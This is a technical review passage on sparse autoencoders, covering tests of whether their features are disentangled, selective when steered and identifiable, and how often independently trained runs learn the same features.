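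This debate partly determines how different the two goals are. Monosemanticity requires only a high D, while the strict disentangled ideal, with one coordinate per factor, also requires a high C. Under Ridgeway and Mozer's looser definition, the 57-feature code for Shapes3D would count as disentangled, because it is modular and a linear classifier can read every factor from it.

### The need for a list

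Each column of R represents a known factor, so computing D or C requires a list of factors and their values for each input. Eastwood and Williams therefore limited their method to synthetic data.

An incomplete list of concepts can make features look better than they are. Carbonneau and colleagues tested perfect codes for eight factors while measuring only some of them, and D and C correctly stayed at their maximum. But the same tolerance for missing factors hides polysemantic features. If a neuron responds to cats and cars but the list includes only cats, its row has a single nonzero entry and its modularity is 1.

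When concepts overlap, a feature can lose modularity even though it tracks a single concept. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where colour depends on the type of fruit, so a feature for one also carries information about the other. For text, a list of concepts might include both "bridges" and "San Francisco". A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would help to predict both, which would reduce its modularity.

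There may also be more than one correct list of concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with features for just temperature and current contains all the information, as does a code with a feature for each of the four. Which list is appropriate depends on what the researcher wants to know and can't be determined from the code alone.

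Shu and colleagues propose tests that need fewer labels. The tests need only pairs of inputs that share a factor, such as photographs of different people wearing the same glasses, and nobody has to record what kind of glasses they are. But someone still has to decide that glasses are a factor and collect the pairs, which is not feasible for millions of features that nobody has named.

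## Tests on concepts with known labels

Researchers can't list every concept in ordinary text, but they can choose a few and generate text from them. Mueller and colleagues used such text to test whether SAE features are disentangled. They measured which labelled concepts each feature responded to, then changed features inside a running language model and measured which concepts changed.

### Sentences with four labels

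Mueller and colleagues wrote a probabilistic grammar and used it to generate 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), which makes 11 possible values in all. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

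Real concepts often occur together, so the researchers made the correlation between two values adjustable. To link science with positive sentiment, they trained on more sentences that had both, up to a complete correlation. The two values stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences. A feature that had merged them would therefore also respond to fantasy sentences with positive sentiment, which would lower its correlation with science.

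They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. These included ReLU and TopK SAEs, SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). An SSAE trains on the difference between the activations for two sentences, so its features represent changes in concepts. For comparison, they included public SAEs trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and linear probes trained with the labels, with one probe for each value.

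The ReLU SAEs were barely sparse, with between 41% and 50% of their features active on a typical input, compared with less than 3% for the TopK SAEs. The ReLU results are therefore weak evidence about sparse features.

### Many features for each concept

For each value, the researchers picked the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations. Probes did much better than SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, when the probes' scores fell sharply. Their lead is unsurprising because only the probes learn from the labels. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts of interest are known in advance.

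Among the types of SAE, SSAEs and TopK SAEs did best. The SSAEs kept their scores even when the two values always occurred together in training, as the theory behind them predicts. The public SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, and were far better at finding the past tense in a second experiment, which linked past tense with passive voice. An SAE may not need special data for a concept if its training text is varied enough.

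Every type of SAE scored highly on modularity, informativeness and explicitness, unlike the models' original activations. Compactness was low.

The high modularity warrants some caution because Mueller and colleagues took their importance values from decision trees, and Eastwood and colleagues found high modularity in raw pixels with the same kind of probe. Having thousands of features for only four concepts may also have raised the score.

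Low compactness could have a harmless cause. The researchers computed it for whole concepts, counting domain as one concept although it has four values. An SAE with one perfect feature for each domain would therefore lose compactness, as the 57-feature code for Shapes3D does. But the loss would be small in a large dictionary. With 4,096 features, a concept spread evenly over four still has a compactness of 1 − log₄₀₉₆ 4 = 0.83.

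The researchers also tested single values, such as whether a sentence is about science. They trained probes that could use only a limited number of features and gradually raised the limit. Accuracy generally stopped improving at about ten features, but for the ReLU SAEs it was still improving at that point. One feature therefore did not fully capture even a yes-or-no concept, so the number of values cannot be the whole explanation. The ten features may not all represent the concept equally well, since some may only correct the mistakes of the best one.

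### Steering one concept at a time

High modularity suggests that changing a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the best feature for each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in. Probes on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

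Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. The researchers defined two scores:

Selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

Independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums include only the values of other concepts. They leave out the other values of value i's own concept because raising science should lower news. Selectivity is high if a feature changes its own value much more than it changes other concepts. Independence is high if a value responds to its own feature much more than to the features for other concepts. Neither score has an upper limit. A feature that changed every value equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, because the sum has seven to nine values.

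The table gives the average scores when the correlation in the training data was 0.1.

| SAE type | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended changes add up to four times the intended change, or about half the intended change for each unrelated value. The TopK SAE on Pythia-70M did much better, with unintended changes of about 15% of the intended change for each value. The sums count a shift in tense twice, as a rise in past and a fall in present, so the scores are worse than they would be if each concept counted once.

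Some individual features were far more selective than the average. Stronger correlations in the training data had no consistent effect on the scores. With a correlation of 0.9, the TopK SAE's selectivity fell to 0.53 on Pythia-70M but rose to 0.67 on Gemma-2-2B.

Steering one feature usually changed the intended concept, but it also changed several others. The researchers had thought it might change the intended concept too little, because compactness was low and other features also carried that concept.

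### Effects that add up but are not selective

Mueller and colleagues also checked whether features interfere with each other. They steered two features separately, added the two effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE they tested.

The effects of steering two features can add even when each feature is poorly selective. Suppose steering feature A raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering feature B raises them by 0.5 and 3. If steering both raises them by 2.5 and 4, the effects add perfectly, yet each feature changes both concepts.

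A simple linear picture shows why this can happen. Steering feature i adds a multiple of its decoder direction dᵢ to the activation. If the later layers read sentiment along a direction w, the effect on sentiment is proportional to w · dᵢ. The effects of steering several features add up whatever their directions, but steering a science feature leaves sentiment unchanged only if its decoder direction is perpendicular to w. Making it perpendicular to the sentiment feature's decoder direction does not guarantee this, because the SAE uses that direction to reconstruct the activation, and w may differ from it.

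In the same picture, a feature's value depends on its encoder direction eᵢ and its threshold, and modularity is calculated from these values alone. The effect of steering the feature depends instead on dᵢ and on everything the model does afterwards. SAE training doesn't require dᵢ to affect only the concept that activates the feature, so a feature that responds only to science can still change sentiment when steered.

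The researchers may have steered the wrong features, because Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the probe for each value. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower, because this method selects features with a strong effect on one concept without penalizing effects on others.

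The strength of the steering is harder to rule out as a cause. Five times a feature's maximum is far outside the range the model normally encounters, which may explain some of the unintended changes. The researchers tried weaker settings when testing whether effects are additive, but reported selectivity only for the strong one.

Mueller and colleagues also list several limits of their study. The generated sentences are much less varied than ordinary text, and the study tests only four concepts, all with distinct categories instead of continuous values. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar limit for images, where tests with known concepts mostly use synthetic data. Mueller and colleagues' study is strong evidence that good detection scores do not guarantee selective steering, but it cannot show how often steering fails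 in practice.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Poor selectivity may be a fault of the SAE, or the model itself may not keep the concepts separate. One way to find out is to use labels to build the best possible features and test whether they are selective. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

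They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. For each value of an attribute, the researchers averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gives a vector u for each value, and they approximated each activation as

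overall average + u(next name) + u(repeated name) + u(order).

To change the next name from John to Mary, one subtracts u(John) and adds u(Mary). The researchers counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did when given the activation from a sentence that contained the new value. The supervised vectors allowed precise edits, so the model keeps these attributes separate enough to change one at a time.

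The SAEs had to make the same edits by removing one feature and adding another. SAEs with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the supervised vectors, although their reconstructions preserved most of the information needed for the task. TopK and gated SAEs, both newer types, did nearly as well as the supervised vectors, especially when the researchers chose the features that brought the activation closest to the target rather than those that best detected the attribute.

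An edit can succeed even if the attributes are not separate. Makelov and colleagues describe an SAE with a feature for every combination of two names and an order. Swapping one feature would make any edit perfectly, but it would replace all three attributes at once. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, and compared it with the amount the supervised vectors removed.

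These results are more favourable to SAEs than those of Mueller and colleagues, possibly for several reasons. Makelov and colleagues allowed their TopK SAE only three active features, equal to the number of attributes, while Mueller and colleagues allowed 128 for four concepts. Makelov and colleagues also swapped in feature values that occur in real sentences, whereas Mueller and colleagues used values five times the maximum. Both groups trained SAEs on narrow text made for the task, which may have helped. When Makelov and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on general web text, the edits were even less accurate.

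The method also depends on choosing the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 Small performs this task, but such analyses exist for very few tasks.

### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an interpretability method can find a feature that controls one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, continent and language.

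Suppose the attribute is continent. The researchers give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the feature's value with the one it has in a sentence about Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes correctly, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

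A method can score about 0.5 without disentangling anything. Replacing the model's whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo would give a Cause of 1 and an Iso near 0, while changing nothing would give a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on the language model Llama2-7B, including an SAE with 16,384 features. A classifier trained on the labels selected the SAE features for each attribute. Their own method scored best overall. It learns from labelled examples how to rotate the activation space so that swapping certain coordinates changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others unchanged. This trains it directly for both parts of the score, while an SAE is trained for neither.

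Perfect scores may be impossible for some attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so a model might not store the two separately. Huang and colleagues treat a failure to separate them as possible evidence of how the model organizes its knowledge. Makelov and colleagues raise the related concern that attributes chosen because they make sense to people may not match the ones a model uses.

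### When a feature's effect depends on the context

The tests so far assume that changing a feature has roughly the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption on Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for every possible next token.

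They used RAVEL's city questions to select features from SAEs with about 65,000 features, keeping those that help determine the model's answer about a city's country. The method is meant to find a small set of features that change the answer when exchanged. They still selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE and 2,828 from the TopK SAE, far more than one for each country. Many of these were active too rarely to analyse, so fewer features probably matter than these counts suggest. Even so, the counts are consistent with the low compactness that Mueller and colleagues found.

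Of the features with enough data, only 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE and 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE changed the output in a single stable direction. Another 14% and 36%, respectively, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. For example, removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

A feature's effect can vary even when the feature doesn't mix concepts. Hoang and colleagues also looked for features that were active on nearly every example of a task in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. In one task, removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Yet across all such tasks and SAEs, only 3 of 239 features had a single stable direction. This makes sense, because copying "apple" and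 copying "car" require the model to favour different words. A feature that supported only copying would score badly on a test of selectivity for fixed concepts, even though it had one function.

### Features that detect without controlling

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how often the same feature can be used for both detection and control. They studied an SAE with 65,536 features trained on activations of the image model CLIP. An automatic tool labeled each feature with the best match from a list of 1,197 visual concepts, and the quality of that match was the feature's interpretability score.

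To measure steerability, they gave a model that answers questions about images a blank white picture and asked what it showed, in exactly one word. They raised one feature and measured how close the answer was in meaning to the feature's label. They then divided the features at the average of each score:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
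| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

About 49% of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. A clear label was therefore a weak predictor of whether raising a feature would produce that concept. The percentages depend on the cutoffs for each property, and the averages used here are not natural cutoffs. The test also measures only whether the intended concept appears in a one-word answer, which can't show what else the feature changed, so even the steerable features may not be selective.

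The link between interpretability and usefulness may be stronger for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering language models, and cites evidence that interpretable features tend to be somewhat more useful for this, especially in JumpReLU SAEs with few active features.

Conversely, a feature can control something it does not detect. This is easiest to see when the true features are known. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues used. In a good SAE, each of the 22 features that the network had stored had a decoder direction close to its own. But for two of them, the matching SAE feature was never active when the stored feature was present.

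Both cases involved two stored features that pointed in opposite directions. The SAE had learned one feature for the line they shared, and its ReLU let through only positive values, so the learned feature detected one of the pair and missed the other. Steering the learned feature in the negative direction still produced the missed one. The problem arises partly because Bal's matching score ignores signs, as the mean correlation coefficient does. A score that included the sign would not have counted these two cases as matches.

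Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found features that detect a concept but don't visibly affect how it appears in the model's output. They trained tiny transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. In the arithmetic model, one SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. Fixing this feature at zero or at a large positive or negative value did not change how many expressions the model wrote in any example the paper shows. Fixing a feature for adjectives in the English model also had essentially no effect.

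Nothing changed here, whereas Mueller and colleagues found that too much changed. Low compactness is one possible explanation. If other features carry the same information, the model can still use them when one is held fixed. Menon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The SAEs were also very sensitive to training choices. With TopK and no normalization, the English model wrote valid sentences 92% of the time when it used the SAE's reconstructions. Normalizing both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced this to 0.4%.

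Menon and colleagues tried to fix the lack of control by adding a term to the training loss. The term penalizes the SAE if blending its codes for two tokens does not produce the same blend of the model's two original outputs. Small changes to the code should then have predictable effects. With this term, the SAE learned features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the model's output as expected, although strong changes made its sentences ungrammatical. The method did not work for other parts of speech, or for brackets and arithmetic. The researchers think the term favours concepts that always have the same effect on the next word, such as adjectives, which can only be followed by nouns in the grammar they used.

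Kulkarni and colleagues used labels instead. They removed the features with the lowest combined scores and added new ones trained to represent concepts chosen by the user. On average, this raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. The original SAE also had no matching feature for between 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists related to its training images, a gap that the added features addressed. But the method needs a list of concepts, which an SAE was meant to make unnecessary.

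## Whether the features found are unique

Researchers can use labels to measure how well a code matches a list of concepts, but not to tell whether it is the only code that fits the data. A code is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering its features. Otherwise, two researchers who apply the same method to the same data may get different features and have no reason to prefer either set. Sparse features are easier to identify than dense factors, but superposition creates other ambiguities.

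### What a rotation can hide

Suppose the images in a set vary in size and brightness, and these two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The mixtures a and b are also independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As with the rotated code of a VAE, a decoder can undo the rotation, so someone who sees only the images cannot tell whether the factors behind them are size and brightness or the two mixtures. A code that is perfectly disentangled for size and brightness is completely entangled for a and b, because changing size alone changes both mixtures.

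Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent latents whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible functions leave each such distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input.

Latents that are not Gaussian can also be mixed without changing their distribution. Suppose two latents fill a square evenly, each ranging from 0 to 1. One can transform each latent so that it becomes Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and map each result back to the range from 0 to 1. The points still fill the square evenly, although a point such as (0.9, 0.5) moves to (0.82, 0.82). The Gaussian step is needed because rotating the square directly would turn it into a diamond.

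*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data would not help. But the theorem applies to arbitrary data, and real images may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. The encoder noise of a beta-VAE is one example of a built-in preference that sometimes favours the right axes.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how reliable such preferences were at the time. They trained more than 12,000 models with six VAE-based methods on seven image sets. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. When they chose the best settings on one image set and used them on another, the resulting model did at least as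 well as a randomly chosen one in only 59% of trials. They found no way to recognize a good run without labels. Newer methods score much higher on some of these image sets, but the theorem applies to them too.

### How zeros reveal the axes

A preference for sparsity can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones. Suppose two independent variables are each nonzero on 5% of inputs. On average, 0.10 coordinates are nonzero per input. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates are nonzero whenever either variable is, unless the two cancel exactly. The probability that at least one variable is nonzero is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the average rises to 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195. Choosing the axes that give the most zeros therefore recovers the original ones. This method fails for two Gaussians, because both coordinates are nonzero on practically every input before and after the rotation.

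The L1 penalty of an SAE also favours the original axes here. If every nonzero value is 1, the average penalty is 0.10 for the original axes and 0.14 for the rotated ones. But merging features that often occur together lowers the penalty, so it favours the wrong code when the variables are usually nonzero. If each variable is 1 on 80% of inputs, the average penalty is 1.60 for the original axes and 1.36 for the rotated ones.

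Properties other than sparsity can also reveal the axes. Independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, can recover independent sources from a linear mixture as long as they are not Gaussian. For example, two independent sources with uniform distributions fill a square evenly, and if the square is rotated, its edges still show the directions of the original axes. Locatello and colleagues note that similar guarantees generally do not exist for nonlinear mixtures, which is why their theorem is discouraging.

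Sparsity also may not make the features unique when the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose the two sparse variables have the same distribution and take both positive and negative values. Swapping them only when their sum is positive gives a new pair with the same distribution and exactly as many zeros. But each new coordinate now responds to two unrelated things. When only one variable is active, the first new coordinate responds to negative values of the first variable and positive values of the second.

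An SAE avoids this problem by assuming that the network's activations are a linear function of the feature values. Unlike Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which is about the data, this assumption is about the network. If a network stored the swapped variables along two directions, an SAE could correctly recover them as the network's features, even though they did not generate the data.

### One activation, several sparse codes

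Counting zeros works well when there are no more features than dimensions. With an overcomplete dictionary, knowing all the feature directions may not be enough to tell which features are active. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 together can produce the same point as feature 2 alone. If two features can be active at once, with positive values, almost every point in the plane has three codes.

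The compressed-sensing bound sets a minimum number of dimensions, but meeting it does not guarantee that a particular dictionary avoids such coincidences. The restricted isometry property does. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1, and let z be a list of feature values with only a few nonzero entries. The property requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

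for every such list, with δ less than 1. In other words, any small group of directions is close enough to perpendicular that no combination of them cancels out.

Codes with at most k active features are unique if D maps no list with 1 to 2k nonzero entries to zero. If two such codes produce the same activation, D maps their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it must be all zeros, and the two codes are the same. In the pentagon, the values 1, −0.618 and 1 for features 1, 2 and 3 cancel exactly, so the condition fails for lists with three nonzero entries.

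In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that a fixed dictionary can allow different sparse codes for the same data. In the simplest version of their construction, two features may be active and the dictionary includes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, but it is also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. For any encoder that uses this dictionary, another encoder therefore gives the same reconstructions with different active features. Two training runs could learn identical dictionaries and still assign different features to the same input.

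The construction is extreme because all its directions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active features, whereas Nelson and colleagues' own SAEs had 40 active features and 768-dimensional activations. The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, but it does not establish how often real SAEs have this problem.

Checking the restricted isometry property in full is infeasible because a dictionary of 4,096 features has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80, the size needed when 40 features can be active. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the inequality to hold only for groups that occur in the data, each made up of the features active on either of two inputs.

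They proved that two SAEs that meet this approximate condition and reconstruct the activations accurately must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The data must also be varied enough that, for example, no two features always appear together. When the researchers formalized the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that another of these assumptions was too weak and replaced it. The remaining difference between the SAEs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, so the guarantee may be loose for SAEs with a substantial error.

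### A more identifiable sparse autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues changed three things in a standard TopK SAE. They let features take negative values, because ordinary SAEs often learn two features that point in opposite directions. They also added a penalty for departing from the approximate condition, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its output in five steps.

To measure the stability of the codes, they trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds and matched their features by direction. For each input, they divided the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. The table gives this overlap and the reconstruction error for artificial data with 4,096 known concepts, for the language model Pythia-160M and for the image model DINOv2. Each row adds one change to the row above.

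| SAE | Artificial: error | Artificial: overlap | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.52 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.36 |

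On the artificial data, the full method recovered almost identical codes every time. The comparison with TopK is somewhat unfair, because the artificial concepts had both positive and negative values. A TopK SAE needs two features for each concept, and it had only 4,096 features.

On real activations, no version had both a lower error and a higher overlap than TopK. An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active features match. Allowing negative values raised the number of matches to about 31 on Pythia, but it also slightly raised the error. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the lowest overlap. But on Pythia, the feature values from its two runs were closer than those from TopK's, with a relative difference of 0.30 instead of 0.49, so the disagreements probably involved weaker features. On DINOv2, the relative difference was about the same for both methods.

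The penalty brought the dictionaries closer to the approximate condition in both models, but raised the overlap only on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect the main remaining obstacle is optimization, meaning that training stops at different solutions depending on where it starts.

### From the data to interpretable features

An SAE can at best undo linear mixing, so it depends on the network representing its features linearly. In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces such linear representations. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026).

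The argument has three steps. First, under certain assumptions about the data, a network that reaches the lowest possible loss on a classification task must represent the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation. The labels give this network information that the learner in Locatello and colleagues' theorem lacks. Second, if those variables are sparse, sparse coding can undo the linear transformation and recover them individually. Third, nobody knows the true variables of real data, so researchers use interpretability scores to check whether the recovery worked.

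Some direct evidence supports linearity. Klindt and colleagues gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the two separate pictures was similar to the activations for the combined one. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat, and the effect was statistically significant over ten examples. Such tests show that a few combinations are roughly additive, which is much weaker than showing that every feature is linear.

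The main weakness is a mismatch between the first two steps. The theorem behind the first step assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as variables. Superposition violates this assumption, so the theorem does not apply when researchers need an overcomplete dictionary. Klindt and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2025 version. They also noted that such theorems often assume dense variables on the surface of a sphere, whereas the second step needs sparse ones. Networks may still represent features linearly in superposition, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

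The second step also assumes a good enough decoder. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder cannot recover sparse codes as well as the best methods, and they suggest this is one reason SAEs do not always find the same features.

The third step assumes that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. This is a reason to prefer size and brightness to their sum and difference, but it does not help to choose between the six numbers of Shapes3D and the 57 yes-or-no features, because both are easy to interpret. People's judgements of similarity also depend on context. In an example from Klindt and colleagues, the odd one out of "apple", "orange" and "android" is "android" if the context is fruit, but "orange" if it is operating systems. High scores may also require little learning. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their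 random starting values, but which scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common tests.

### How often two training runs agree

One can test whether features are unique by training an SAE twice with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, giving both runs the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They matched features separately by encoder and decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

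By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good explanations, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of court cases, so a single run can miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

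Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also studied Pythia-160M and reported an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, using the training settings that gave the highest agreement. This figure is the average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions, not the share of features that two SAEs have in common. The average similarity was 0.96 for the features that were active most often and 0.51 for the rarest.

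In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training data helps by comparing SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. Reconstruction came close to that of the 500-million-token SAE much earlier, so good reconstruction does not imply that the features have stabilized.

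Their results depend heavily on how a match is defined. If two features count as a match whenever the encoder and decoder pairings agree, with no minimum similarity, the same figures are 66.6% and 83.5%. Some of these looser matches pair unrelated features, such as one for medical topics and one for mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues did not compare seeds, however, and their SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. If the SAEs did share starting weights, runs with independent ones would probably agree less.

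In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably individual features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as present in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. But most features were near one extreme or the other, with 52% reappearing in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%.

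The studies use five different definitions of agreement:

| Study | What counts as agreement | Features per SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 32,000 (Pythia); 131,000 (Llama) | 42%; 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Same partner for encoder and decoder, any similarity | 16,000 (Gemma) | 83.5% with 50 million tokens |
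| Gerasimov and colleagues | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with any feature | 16,000 (GPT-2) | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Average decoder similarity of matched pairs | 16,000 (Pythia) | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Overlap of active features on the same input | 4,000 (Pythia) | 0.40 for TopK |

An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with only 42% of features being shared, if the shared pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.68, just below the threshold. But the pairs in Song and colleagues' study were more alike than that. About 83% had a similarity above 0.58, and these must have averaged around 0.9 for the overall mean to reach 0.80. So the definition explains only part of the gap. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder, trained on a different part of the network, selected their settings for agreement and used smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found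 that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

The encoder matters because it determines which features are active. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had an average decoder similarity of 0.81, almost the same as in Song and colleagues' study, but only about 23 of the 40 features active on an input matched. Descriptions of a particular input based on SAE features would therefore agree much less than the decoder directions suggest.

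The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features in an SAE with an L1 penalty were stable, but its reconstructions were worse than those of a TopK SAE. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. In Song's study, many features of the ordinary L1 SAE were almost never active, which lowered its average stability.

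One-to-one matching can also understate how much two runs agree. If one run represents a concept with a single feature and the other splits it into two narrower ones, at least one of the narrower features will lack a proper partner. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing groups of features and whole dictionaries as well. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares features by their effects, testing whether removing each of two matched features changes the network's output in the same way. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

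### Why some features keep changing

The unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and automatic explanations were more likely to describe them as responding to fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for their less frequent activation. Most of what an SAE captures is therefore more reproducible than a simple count of features implies. More training reduced the share of unstable features only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

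The directions of individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs find the same region but represent it with different axes, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale.

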